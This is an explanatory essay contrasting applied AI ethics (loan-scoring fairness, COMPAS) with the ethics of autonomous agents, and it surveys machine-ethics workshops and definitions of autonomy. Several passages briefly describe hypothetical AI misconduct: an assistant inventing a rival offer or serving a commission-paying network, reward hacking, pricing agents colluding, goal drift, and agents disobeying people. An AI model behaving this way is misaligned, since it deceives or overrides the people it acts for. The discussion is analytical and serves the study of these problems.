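# The Ethics, Safety and Trustworthiness of Autonomous Agents Compared with the Ethics of AI Applications

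## Two kinds of ethical question about AI

The ethics of artificial intelligence is the branch of applied ethics concerned with how people should build and use AI systems, and how those systems should behave. Its best-known questions concern organisations that use AI for a set purpose, such as a court that scores defendants for their risk of reoffending, an employer that uses software to sort job applications, or a police force that searches crowds for a face. The concern in these cases is how the product affects the people it is used on. Other questions arise when an AI system chooses and carries out actions itself. These include what the system should do, how anyone can check beforehand that it will do it, when it makes sense to rely on the system, and who is responsible for its actions.

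### A loan score and a phone contract

A bank might use a model built from the records of past borrowers to decide who gets a loan. The model uses an applicant's income, debts and credit history to estimate the probability that they will repay. The bank chooses a cut-off in advance and lends to everyone who scores above it. The model does not look for customers or move money. It is an *AI application* because a person or organisation uses it for a defined purpose, and people either act on its output or approve the consequences beforehand.

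A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants faces some obvious ethical questions. Does it turn away creditworthy people from one ethnic group more often than from another? Can a refused applicant find out why, and challenge a mistake? Did past borrowers agree to this use of their records? What happens to the loan officers? Should the bank lend by score at all if the scores carry forward the effects of earlier discrimination?

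Suppose a user tells an AI assistant, "get me a better mobile phone contract". The assistant fetches a list of contracts from a price-comparison site, picks one, authorises the switch, cancels the old contract and arranges to pay the cancellation fee from the user's bank account. Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues (2025) gave this example in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* and expected such assistants in the near future. Some of these capabilities are already available. In *AI shopping agents*, the law firm CMS describes Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature, which lets US customers buy from other companies' websites without leaving Amazon.

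Nobody has told this assistant what "better" means. The cheapest offer may tie the user in for two years or have poor reception at the user's home. If the assistant cancels the old contract first and the new provider then turns the user down, the user has no phone service. Should it check with the user before acting? Gabriel and colleagues point out that an assistant that asks too little makes serious mistakes, while one that asks too much is hardly worth having. May it invent a rival offer to get a discount from the old provider? How much of the user's personal data may it hand over to get a quote? And if the company that built it earns commission from one of the networks, whose interests does it serve?

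The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes the change in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) as a shift "from using tools to delegating outcomes". The first risks it lists are that the agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may make errors that cost money, but it also includes biased results, opaque decisions, over-reliance and loss of privacy. Several of these could also apply to the loan model. The phone assistant therefore raises most of the old questions as well as some new ones, so agents are not a wholly separate subject.

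An *agent* perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. An *autonomous agent* does this without step-by-step human direction, though philosophers and engineers disagree about how much independence the word "autonomous" requires. The phone assistant is a *language-model agent*, meaning that its choices come from a trained language model connected to tools such as a browser and a payment service. Much of the older research concerned *symbolic agents*, whose beliefs, goals and rules programmers write out in a logical language that people can inspect. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Here the principal is the phone user, but if a phone network ran its own agent to deal with customers, the network would be the principal. Under the CMA's guidance to businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a firm in that position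 is responsible for its agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company designed the agent.

### How applied AI ethics works

*Applied AI ethics* studies how AI applications affect people, mainly through bias, opacity, loss of privacy, manipulation and effects on work. The field has working methods, though critics sometimes treat it as a collection of complaints. Its most developed methods concern fairness.

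Deleting the applicant's sex or ethnicity from the data does not work well as a remedy for bias. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, explains that many seemingly harmless features correlate slightly with group membership. One such feature reveals little, but a few hundred together can identify the group with high accuracy, so a model that relied on the deleted column will recover the same information from the others.

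Researchers therefore measure outcomes. The *false negative rate* for a group is the share of its creditworthy members whom the bank refuses. Kannan (2023), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, uses bank loans to explain why one might want this rate to be the same for every group: a loan is an opportunity, so equal rates amount to a form of "equality of opportunity". Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, with these (invented) results:

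| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Of these, the bank approves | 720 | 360 |
| Of these, the bank refuses | 80 | 140 |
| Applicants who would default | 200 | 500 |
| Of these, the bank approves | 80 | 40 |
| False negative rate | 80/800 = 10% | 140/500 = 28% |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 720/800 = 90% | 360/400 = 90% |

The model treats the groups alike by the measure in the last row, since approved borrowers are equally likely to repay in both. But the row above shows that creditworthy applicants in group B are almost three times as likely to be refused as those in group A. The bank could lower the cut-off for group B until it refused only 50 of the 500 creditworthy applicants. It would then also approve more applicants who would not repay, say 100 instead of 40. Both groups would have a false negative rate of 10%, but only 450 of the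 550 approved borrowers in group B, or 82%, would repay.

Better modelling would shrink this conflict, but short of perfect prediction it would not remove it. Call the share of a group who would repay *p*, the share of approved borrowers who repay *v*, the false negative rate *n*, and the false positive rate (the share of would-be defaulters whom the bank approves) *f*. Approved repayers make up p(1 − n) of the group, and there are (1 − v)/v approved defaulters for each of them. Dividing by the share who would default gives

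f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − n).

If two groups have the same *v* and *n* but different *p*, their false positive rates must differ, unless no approved borrower defaults or the bank approves nobody.

The same arithmetic lay behind the dispute that launched the field. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used a score called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The company behind the score replied that, among defendants labelled high-risk, about the same fraction of each group reoffended. The Stanford MS&E 125 course notes *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* point out that both claims were correct on the same data. Which claim matters more is a moral question about who should bear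 the harm from mistakes.

Some scholars doubt that any such formula captures fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* cites Green and Hu, who object that calling a clash between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The false negative rate is also hard to measure, because it depends on who would have repaid, and a bank rarely learns that about the people it refused.

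The other methods need less mathematics. In an audit, someone other than the developer runs the system on real or test cases and compares the results across groups. New York City requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools. In an impact assessment, an organisation writes down, before using a system, whom the system will affect, what could go wrong and what the organisation will do about it. Explanations are meant to show refused applicants which facts counted against them, and to show experts what pattern a machine-learning model has picked up, which they often cannot tell. European data protection law gives people something like a right to an explanation, though lawyers dispute how far it goes. Many in the field would say that all these methods come too late if nobody has first asked whose interests the system serves. They want the people affected to have a say in the design, or in whether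 to build the system at all.

Nearly all of these methods would be useful for the phone assistant. An audit of ten thousand switches could show that older customers end up with worse deals. The audit would be less help in deciding whether, in a particular case, the assistant should have cancelled before it signed, because that requires someone to say what the right action would have been.

### Objects and subjects

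Vincent Müller gave this difference its standard formulation in the 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. Müller treats AI systems as *objects*, tools that people make and use, when discussing privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias, human-robot interaction, employment and the effects of autonomy. The entry treats them as *subjects*, whose own conduct can be judged, when discussing machine ethics and whether a machine can be a moral agent, a being that has obligations and deserves blame for breaking them. The final draft (Müller, 2020) calls the first category "Ethics for the Use of AI & Robotics Systems" and the second "Ethics for AI & Robotics Systems".

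"Was the bank right to rely on that score?" is a question about an object, whereas "Was it right to cancel the old contract at that point?" is about a subject, at least if the question concerns the assistant's choice and not the user's decision to delegate. One can ask the second question without assuming that the assistant is conscious or deserves blame, just as people ask whether a chess program made the right move without assuming either of those things about the program.

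The same machine can fall on both sides, depending on the question. Although self-driving cars and autonomous weapons were the most obvious agents of the time, Müller discussed them on the *object* side because people build them, deploy them and bear the risk. But whether to program a car to drive by the rules or in its passengers' interest was, for Müller, a standard problem of machine ethics.

Müller was also rather cool about the subject side. It does not follow from the fact that machines act in ways that matter ethically that they need an ethics of their own. On a weak reading, machine ethics takes in ordinary product safety, which seems too little to count as "having an ethics". On a strong reading it concerns artificial moral agents, and there may not be any. (The philosopher James Moor's four kinds of ethical agent are an attempt to fill in the space between.)

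The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replaced this entry with a rewritten one on 27 March 2026, according to its *New in this Archive*. The new *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* is organised by problem rather than by objects and subjects. It covers privacy, manipulation, opacity, fairness, human-robot interaction, autonomous systems, moral status and responsibility, superintelligence, society and politics, and policy. The phrase remains in a short subsection on machine ethics, where Müller adds that the weak version is identical to what people now usually call the ethics of design.

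That challenges anyone who thinks agents need a separate ethics. If Müller is right, "what should the phone assistant do?" is short for asking what its designers should have made it do, and designers have always faced questions like that. But Müller still keeps the old question, since the closing note distinguishes what people should do with these systems from "what the systems themselves should do". Müller also remarks, when discussing manipulation, that once someone hands their decisions to an AI agent, there is no need to manipulate the person any more. An encyclopedia's table of contents is weak evidence either way, because Müller ordered the topics by ethical problem to suit a philosophical reference work, and notes that other surveys start from policy or from the safety of particular technologies.

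### Five research communities

At least five groups of researchers work on these questions, and they would notice different things about the phone assistant. Researchers in applied AI ethics would ask who gets the worse deals and where the customers' data goes.

*Machine ethics* studies how machines should behave and how to build ethical considerations into their decisions. The question of the invented rival offer belongs to this field. Susan Anderson, one of its founders, wanted a machine that follows "an ideal ethical principle or set of principles", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The field's first publications date from the early 2000s. The neighbouring field of robot ethics is mostly about how humans design and use robots.

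Research on *multi-agent systems*, a branch of computer science, studies what happens when several agents interact, each with its own goals and often its own principal. If the user's assistant negotiates with the phone network's agent, someone has to design the rules of the negotiation, and perhaps penalties for breaking them. Practitioners of *formal verification*, another branch of computer science, write down precisely what a system must and must not do, for instance "never cancel the old contract until the new one is active", and then try to prove that the system cannot break the rule. Philosophical surveys tend to cover this work briefly; Müller mentions "verifiable AI" only in passing.

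*AI safety* grew out of worries that very capable systems might escape human control. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these worries into engineering problems, such as harmful side effects and "reward hacking", where a system meets its objective as literally stated but defeats the purpose. For example, an assistant told to cut a monthly phone bill might choose a contract with no data allowance. Müller regards technical safety work as closely related to ethics but not identical to it, partly because some ethical considerations do not concern consequences, and some harms are already happening and so are not risks.

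Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers, two of these groups, work together. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and mapped their co-authorships. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one group, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the groups. Roytburg and Miller attribute the split to different explanations of why AI systems fail. Safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers see social institutions reproducing existing inequities through AI. Ethics researchers complain that talk of future catastrophe distracts from people whom AI harms today, and safety researchers complain that calls for justice are too vague for an engineer to act on.

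The gap is probably less sharp than the headline figure suggests. When Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keyword, 51% of the authors with two or more papers had work on both sides. The twelve conferences they covered leave out the main meetings on multi-agent systems and formal verification, so their figures don't measure how often people who prove things about agents work with people who audit loan models.

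## What workshops and symposia have asked about agents

Researchers in multi-agent systems and formal verification, whose main conferences are missing from Roytburg and Miller's figures, have held their own workshops with philosophers for about twenty years. *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop*, by Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues, traces machine ethics as a field of computer science to a 2005 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Most of the later meetings were small, and their reports mainly record what the organisers and participants thought. The reports are good evidence of which questions specialists thought worth asking, and when, but provide little evidence about how agents behave.

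### 2016: how to build a moral agent

The workshop on Ethics in the Design of Intelligent Agents (EDIA) took place in The Hague on 30 August 2016, during the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. In *Preface*, its organisers, Bonnet, Harbers and colleagues, set two guiding questions: what organisations, norms, policy models and logical frameworks could control agents' autonomous behaviour "in a moral way", and what it means to be a responsible designer of agents.

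The organisers added six more specific questions. How should designers encode moral behaviour, and which ethical system should they use? Should the user have the final say over a device's moral character? When, if ever, may an agent take control from a human operator? Should an agent trust or cooperate with another built on different moral principles? How far should society hold researchers and designers responsible for what they make? None of the six is about bias, although the longer list of topics included privacy and "computational justice". The organisers' example was a self-driving car. Other drivers may find it easier to predict if it drives as people do instead of following the road rules to the letter, so a designer has to weigh obedience to rules against safety.

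The organisers accepted nine of the ten papers they received, and EDIA's *Workshop program* (2016) lists four on ethical issues and applications and five on ethical models. The applications included a platform for mass online deliberation, a project on the ethics of automated vehicles, and case studies for an assistant that gives reminders to people with special needs. The models included one of how different ethical frameworks answer the same dilemma, one of the moral systems of societies of agents, and one of agents that manage financial assets ethically. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues worked on the logic of "if I were you" statements about duty. Bruno Mermet and Gaële Simon presented a way to verify the ethical properties of multi-agent systems, and Matthias Rolf and Nigel Crook asked what happens if robots create new goals.

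Three months earlier, 26 researchers had spent five days on similar questions at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science retreat in south-west Germany. They included the machine ethics pioneers Susan and Michael Anderson and James Moor, along with logicians, economists, roboticists and lawyers. The roboticist Alan Winfield, one of the organisers, wrote in his blog post *Engineering Moral Agents* (Winfield, 2016) that the aim was to develop ethical rules that engineers could build into autonomous systems, that users, regulators and lawyers could understand, and that could be certified as correct.

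The participants compared two ways to build moral reasoning into a system, which Fisher, List and colleagues call the constraint-based and training approaches in *Engineering Moral Machines*. In the constraint-based approach, people write down the rules and the system checks its actions against them. This makes it possible, at least in principle, to prove that the moral reasoning works as intended, but nobody has a complete formal statement of common-sense morality. The training approach doesn't need one, because the system learns from examples of moral problems paired with the right answers. But somebody has to supply the answers, philosophers disagree about many of them, and the trained system may be unable to explain its choices.

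The participants then split into two groups. The first discussed how to put moral theories into a form that a machine could use, with cases such as one from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In that case, equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting very painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Waiting until the match ends would not make the injury worse, though the shocks would continue. The problem is whether the number of people watching matters to the decision.

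One option is to write duties directly in a logical language, which can accommodate several competing moral theories. A second, from economics, gives everyone affected a welfare score and maximises the expected total. Under this approach, enough disappointed viewers will outweigh Jones's pain, which is a reason to doubt either the approach or the scores. Christian List presented a third, developed with Franz Dietrich, which specifies which properties of an action matter in a given context and how to rank sets of them. These properties need not be consequences, and might include whether the action breaks a local rule. The group concluded that one can restate some moral theories in terms of consequences only by stretching the word "consequence", and that doing so freely would leave a programmer with nothing useful.

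The second group discussed how to build such systems. It wanted some of them, such as driverless cars, to carry an "ethical black box" that records their moral decision-making for accident investigators. Its members also worried that a manufacturer might export one culture's morality to another, and that users might tamper with the system. In the closing discussion Kai Spiekermann, a political philosopher, questioned whether a complete moral code was needed, since people don't have one and argue passionately about hard cases. Spiekermann suggested building systems that can reason about moral choices and justify them.

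Schloss Dagstuhl's *Engineering Moral Agents* (2016) reports that the machine-learning community was "severely under-represented" at the seminar. In hindsight this was the seminar's main weakness, because the participants knew far more about constraints than about training, and the language-model agents that people now use are products of training.

Nine of the 2016 participants later wrote a position paper, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017). They describe an agent that is unsure whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake. No moral philosopher would spend time on that question, but a machine has no common sense unless someone supplies it, so they asked philosophers for a minimal theory of what a machine must know. A language model can easily answer the question about the cake, but that doesn't settle whether an agent will reliably act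 on such knowledge, an issue that came up again at Oxford in 2025.

### 2019: trust, and who is responsible

Three of the four organisers ran a second Dagstuhl seminar in April 2019, with 35 participants, and invited more people who study how humans and robots interact than they had to the first. In *Ethics and Trust*, Fisher, List and colleagues (2019) asked mainly whether robots will behave as people would want and whether people can trust robots to act for their benefit. They thought these concerns were holding back autonomous systems more than any engineering problem was, but the seminar did not test this opinion.

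After a day of tutorials and short talks, including several on different kinds of trust, the participants worked on four topics. One group studied how trust changes and how to repair it after a failure. Another debated whether AI systems could be moral agents. Two subgroups worked on how to build ethical and trustworthy systems in practice, and the last group looked at the gap between what people expect of robots and what robots can do. The seminar's key issues also included "algorithmic bias", a topic in applied AI ethics.

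The tutorial speakers disagreed about how much ethics to expect of a machine. Raja Chatila, a roboticist, argued that machines cannot make ethical decisions and that the duties fall on their designers. The philosopher Thomas Powers proposed a modest "coded ethics", in which engineers start from accepted rules for a particular setting and add more whenever a new capability threatens something people value. Under this approach, the phone assistant would need new rules as soon as it could make payments. The organisers admitted at the end that the seminar had given too little attention to the people who work with these systems, and they wanted sociologists of technology at future meetings.

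A one-day workshop, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Agents (RAIA), followed in Montreal on 14 May at AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems. RAIA's *Call for papers* named three areas: responsible design, machine ethics, and values in multicultural societies. It also stated that agents are artefacts and bear no responsibility, so people can delegate control to them without delegating responsibility or liability. The organisers of the 2016 Dagstuhl seminar had left this question more open, listing the "possibility and necessity" of transferring responsibility from designers to agents among the field's concerns.

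The RAIA (2019) programme had five talks. Three covered a formal account of value alignment, accountability in organisations of agents, and recommender systems. The other two covered detecting bias and discrimination in language, and fairness between groups when choosing which members of a social network to reach so that a message spreads. An applied AI ethics conference could have accepted either of these two. In practice, researchers who worked on agents had not excluded fairness from their programmes.

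### 2024: the concentration on fairness

The Dagstuhl seminar of March 2024 brought in more people from machine learning and software verification. Its organisers thought AI ethics had become lopsided. In *Trustworthiness and Responsibility in AI*, Belle, Chockler and colleagues wrote that recent manifestos, position papers and policy recommendations had dealt mainly with fairness, accountability and transparency, and most of all with fairness. They explained that fairness between individuals or groups "seems relatively easier to define precisely".

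They did not count papers, so this is an informed impression. The explanation is plausible, since a false negative rate is much easier to define than a rule for when an agent should stop and ask. But a precise definition does not settle much, as the conflicting measures in the loan example showed.

The organisers were interested in how to find the cause when an autonomous system fails, which can be hard because such systems contain many parts. If the phone assistant leaves its user without service, the cause might be the language model, an out-of-date price list or the tool that cancels contracts. The participants also asked how to turn deliberately vague regulations into rules a machine can check, and what is lost in doing so. Sander Beckers proposed a formal definition of moral responsibility based on what an action caused and what the agent was aware of. Language models were also on the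 agenda by then, and Jan Broersen, who had attended both earlier seminars, asked whether it is correct to think of chatbots as agents in a conversation.

The report's summary ends with seventeen open questions, which the participants said they could answer only partly. The questions are mainly about explanation, blame and verification. None is about which moral theory a machine should follow, although half of the group work in 2016 had gone into formalising such theories.

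### The formal tradition carries on

The older questions survived in a series of small workshops at the University of Manchester called Formal Ethical Agents and Robots (FEAR). The first took place on 11 November 2024, alongside a conference on formal methods. Dennis (2024), in *Workshop on Formal Ethical Agents and Robots*, invited work on six topics:

- logics for morality and ethics
- ways to represent ethical theories and ethically relevant facts
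- computational models of morality
- specification of ethical reasoning and behaviour
- verification of ethical reasoning and behaviour
- formal models of accountability

The calls for FEAR (2025) and FEAR (2026) repeat the same list of six, but the talks have varied more. In 2025 Marina De Vos explained how a system could revise its norms while it runs, using the experience of the agents subject to them, because rules that designers fix in advance soon become irrelevant. Vivek Nallur presented a way to tune a robot's "character" to the ethics of a particular place, using a simulated home for an elderly resident as the test case.

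The 2026 meeting opened with a day of tutorials on 2 November. *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here* (Scallan, 2026) describes a theologian, Malcolm Brown, asking whether people want AI that is more like a human or AI that lets them be fully human themselves. The economist Marcus Pivato, who had also attended the 2016 and 2019 seminars, spoke on how to choose when unsure which moral theory is right. One proposal treats the theories as voters. It ranks the available actions under each theory, gives each action points for its place in each ranking, and chooses the action with the highest total. Radu Calinescu introduced a method for turning social and legal expectations into rules that software can check. The community is still small, but Louise Dennis, the programme chair, called it "lively" and recalled only about five people at the first FEAR workshop.

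Dennis, Michael Fisher and Marija Slavkovik, all regulars at the earlier meetings, helped organise a larger workshop at the AAAI conference in Singapore in January 2026. PlanetKR's *AAAI Machine Ethics Workshop First CFP* repeats FEAR's six topics and adds others, such as ethical reinforcement learning. The *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* (2026) also challenges the tradition by raising the question of whether humans can specify all ethical requirements in advance. Some of the organisers want to study "emergent" machine ethics, meaning norms that arise from interactions between AI systems without anyone writing them. They regard this as a complement to formal methods.

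It should be a complement, because the norms that emerge among agents may be bad. For example, pricing agents at competing banks could start keeping prices high without being told to collude, a risk that participants raised at Oxford the previous summer.

### 2025 and 2026: agents on the market

The Oxford symposium met at Balliol College in the summer of 2025 and drew academics, students and people from industry. It had three panels, on what AI agents are, on work, and on information and democracy. Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert summarise the discussion in *Reckoning with AI Agents* without saying who said what, because the meeting followed the Chatham House Rule.

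Much of the discussion concerned the phone assistant's trade-off between asking the user too little and asking too much. Some participants thought that human oversight could decline into "babysitting", and suggested treating autonomy as a set of permissions that people can adjust. The phone assistant might search for contracts freely but need the user's approval to cancel one. A less obvious problem, raised in the banking discussion, is that agents may break two assumptions behind many existing controls: that a human makes the final decision, and that the firm can run the system again and get the same output.

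The participants also returned to the problem of common sense. A person sent to fetch coffee needs no instruction to go round a child standing in the way, but the participants thought that designers must explicitly represent and enforce such constraints for a robot. They also expected agents to inherit familiar faults, including bias and opacity, from their underlying models.

Simon and colleagues wrote that the new agents had not yet become "either hugely useful or deeply concerning". Organisers of machine-learning workshops were soon much more worried. The first workshop on Agents in the Wild, at the ICLR conference in Rio in 2026, received 235 submissions, about ten times as many as the AAAI machine ethics workshop that January. Machine-learning conferences are huge, so the figure partly reflects the size of the field. ICML's *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild* says that agents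 pose different problems from language models alone, partly because their actions can have irreversible consequences. The organisers also point to online communities where agents interact with one another under minimal human oversight. *The Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild*, due at NeurIPS in December 2026, emphasises attacks and agents with persistent memory.

*Agents in the Wild* (Song, Wang and colleagues) calls the first of these workshops "the first dedicated venue" for its subject. That is fair only if "in the wild" means recent agents acting on the open internet, because other workshops on agents began earlier. EXTRAAMAS (2026), for example, belongs to a series on explainable and trustworthy agents that has run at AAMAS since 2019.

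Still, the new list of topics differs from the old ones. Agents in the Wild (2026) lists twelve, including security, hallucination, benchmarks, agents that operate computers, and coordination over long tasks. Fairness and bias are a separate topic, and "Ethics, society, and governing of agents" comes last. The list includes neither ethical theories nor logics for morality. Security is also in the workshop's title, whereas at Dagstuhl in 2016 malicious interference, the "dark side" of moral machines, was one concern among many.

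Verification is still discussed at workshops, though its meaning may be shifting. It is a topic of AAAI's *How Can We Trust and Control Agentic AI?* (2026), a workshop on language-model agents held in the same week as the machine ethics workshop. One talk there presented an evaluation of how well agents keep to the constraints of a travel plan. The evaluation tested agents on examples, whereas the verification researchers at Dagstuhl had hoped for proofs.

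The workshops at AAMAS 2026, the multi-agent conference in Cyprus, were closer to EDIA's agenda. COINE's *Call for Papers* (2026) concerned the coordination of humans and artificial agents in open systems, where the participants and their goals can change. The organisers of another workshop there asked whether agents should always obey. Mirsky (2025) argues in *The 5th Workshop on Rebellious and Disobedient Agents in AI* that they sometimes should not, for instance when refusing would prevent harm. According to HIVEMIND's *Trustworthy AI is becoming harder to define* (2026), software engineers at a workshop in Munich similarly asked how far a group of agents should adapt without human involvement.

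The broadest recent list came from a journal. The guest editors of AI and Ethics' *AI Agents*, a call for papers with a deadline in May 2026, declare existing frameworks "inadequate" for agents and set out ten areas of research:

1. relationships between humans and agents, including the tendency to treat agents as people
2. plural values across cultures
3. groups of agents and the behaviour that emerges from them
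4. evaluation in real use
5. alignment of agents that make their own plans
6. responsibility, accountability and liability
7. transparency of actions
8. goal drift, where an agent gradually redefines its goals
9. integration into institutions
10. security and misuse

Editors who want submissions have a reason to stress that their subject is new, and the list only partly supports that claim. People who study recommender systems or medical AI already work on plural values, responsibility, transparency and misuse. Goal drift and the behaviour of groups of agents have a stronger claim to being new, but Rolf and Crook were already asking about robots with new goals in 2016. The editors also ask whether accountability can apply to artefacts that lack intentions, which RAIA's organisers had already answered with an unqualified no.

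### Which questions need an agent

Calls for two applied workshops show how much the agendas overlap. ICLR's *Responsible AI (RAI)*, for a 2021 workshop, starts from decisions about people in employment, credit, policing and healthcare, and names safety, interpretability and robustness among its ideals. LAMSADE's *Purpose and topics*, for a workshop on socially responsible algorithms, lists fairness, explanation, trust and privacy. It also includes the question of who is liable when autonomous artefacts are involved, so the applied side was considering responsibility for agents too.

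The table below marks a question "agents only" if it makes little sense for an AI application. A loan model cannot refuse an instruction or bargain with another loan model. A few marks are debatable. The bank also has to decide which loan refusals an officer should review, but it can settle that once, whereas the question may arise at every step for the phone assistant. Engineers also verify properties of models that only make predictions, so only proofs about a choice of action require an agent.

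| Recurring question | Some of the meetings and calls that raised it | Would an applied AI ethics meeting ask it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system treat some groups worse than others? | Dagstuhl 2019, RAIA 2019, Agents in the Wild 2026 | Yes |
| Can people find out why it did what it did? | EDIA 2016, Dagstuhl 2024, AI and Ethics 2026 | Yes |
| Who is responsible when it causes harm? | EDIA 2016, RAIA 2019, Dagstuhl 2024, AI and Ethics 2026 | Yes |
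| Whose values should it reflect when cultures disagree? | Dagstuhl 2016, RAIA 2019, FEAR 2025 | Yes |
| Do people trust it too much or too little? | Dagstuhl 2019, Oxford 2025 | Yes |
| How can its makers prevent attacks and misuse? | Dagstuhl 2016, Oxford 2025, Agents in the Wild 2026 | Yes |
| Which decisions must stay with a person? | Oxford 2025, Munich 2026 | Yes, though less often |
| Which moral rules should guide its choice of action? | EDIA 2016, Dagstuhl 2016, FEAR 2024 | No, agents only |
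| Can anyone prove that it will not choose a forbidden action? | Dagstuhl 2016, FEAR 2024 | No, agents only |
| May it disobey a person or take over control? | EDIA 2016, AAMAS 2026 | No, agents only |
| Should it cooperate with agents that follow other principles? | EDIA 2016 | No, agents only |
| What if its goals or norms change while it is running? | EDIA 2016, FEAR 2025, AI and Ethics 2026 | No, agents only |

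## Does acting on its own make a system need a different ethics?

The questions that arise only for agents all depend on the system picking its own actions. Whether such a system needs a different ethics depends partly on what "autonomy" means, and researchers use the word for several different things.

### Three meanings of autonomy

A working group at the 2019 Dagstuhl seminar found no standard definition of autonomy, even among researchers who study agents. Fisher and colleagues list the definitions the group considered and the three it focused on.

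The most modest definition is that an autonomous system pursues goals that people have set, without direct intervention. The group credited this definition to the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. Both the phone assistant and a driverless taxi are autonomous in this sense. In a tutorial at the same seminar, Raja Chatila treated autonomy as relative to a domain and a task. On his view, a system is autonomous as long as it still gets the job done when its surroundings change. A script that crashes whenever the price-comparison site moves a button has very little autonomy, less than an assistant that finds the button again.

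A more demanding definition requires the system to revise its own goals or preferences. The phone assistant would qualify if it stopped trying to save money and decided that the user ought to make fewer calls. It is hard to say exactly what this involves, since a system would presumably choose its preferences on the basis of other preferences, and the group wondered whether this leads to an infinite regress. Most current agents would not meet this definition. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that people still set the end goals of most AI agents, which are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans.

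The group also considered a definition based on prediction, under which a system is autonomous if running it is the only way, or the best way, to find out what it will do. This definition seems too broad, because running a weather model is the best way to find out what it will forecast, and the same is true of a loan scorer that uses a large neural network. Predictability also depends on who is doing the predicting. *Limits of Autonomy* (Bryson, 2026) reports a pilot study in which making a humanoid robot more transparent helped people understand it and also made it seem less autonomous. It was only a pilot, but it suggests that some of the autonomy people see in a machine comes from not knowing how it works.

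The choice of definition matters for verification, which checks a system against a specification. If people set the goal, they have at least part of a specification. If the system can replace the goal, engineers may prove that it meets a specification that no longer describes its goal. If nobody can tell what the system will do without running it, engineers may have to rely on testing.

The modest definition is enough to support the case for a distinct ethics, because an agent that never questions its goal can still choose a bad way to reach it.

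### Doing the work and having the final say

"Without intervention" is still ambiguous. In *Agentic AI and the Algorithm of Good*, Gounaris and Kosteletos (2026) separate *technical autonomy*, the ability to operate unaided, from *decisional autonomy*, which is having the final say. An assistant might spend an hour comparing tariffs, haggle with three networks and then present one offer for the user to accept or reject. It would have a lot of technical autonomy but almost no decisional autonomy.

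The loan scorer is nearly the reverse. It does one small calculation when the bank gives it the data, but if no loan officer looks at individual cases, its score determines the result for each applicant. A simple application can therefore affect people's lives more than a sophisticated agent does. The loan scorer is still an application because the bank approved both possible results, and the rule for choosing between them, in advance.

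Writers on agents often leave unclear what they mean by autonomy. In *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) had two language models label 177 papers, mostly about agents for social good, using only titles and abstracts. The models agreed on the system's level of autonomy, from "advisory" to "fully autonomous", for 68% of the papers, compared with 83% for the type of agent. Nemkova and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to ambiguity in the field. The scale may also be a cause, since "advisory" describes who has the final say, while "fully autonomous" could describe either that or how much the system does on its own.

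*(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that software teams list what an agent may do alone and what it may only propose. This is a version of the adjustable permissions that participants suggested at Oxford.

### Four dimensions of agency

Autonomy is only one way agents differ. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, add three more and grade each from 0 to 5.

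*Autonomy* is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Its levels are adapted from the car industry's scale for automated driving. At level 1 the system automates a single task. At level 3 it does most tasks by itself but relies on its principal for critical decisions, and at level 5 it does everything without oversight.

*Efficacy* is the ability to perceive and affect an environment. The score combines the size of the agent's impact (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) with the kind of environment, which may be simulated, "mediated" (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. Constrained impact in a simulated environment scores 1, and each step up on either scale adds a point, so comprehensive impact in a physical environment scores 5. A system that can only observe scores 0 in any environment.

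*Goal complexity* ranges from having no goal, to pursuing one goal directly, to balancing and sequencing many sub-goals at level 4. An agent at level 5 can also interpret vague goals and generate its own without limit. *Generality* is the range of tasks the agent can handle, from one speciality to everything human minds do.

In the table below, the self-driving car's scores are those Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Waymo's robotaxi. The other rows apply their definitions to systems they did not score, and another rater might well change a few of those scores by a point.

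| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Loan scorer | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Video recommender | 1 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Phone assistant | 3, or 4 if it never asks | 3 | 4 | 2 or 3 |

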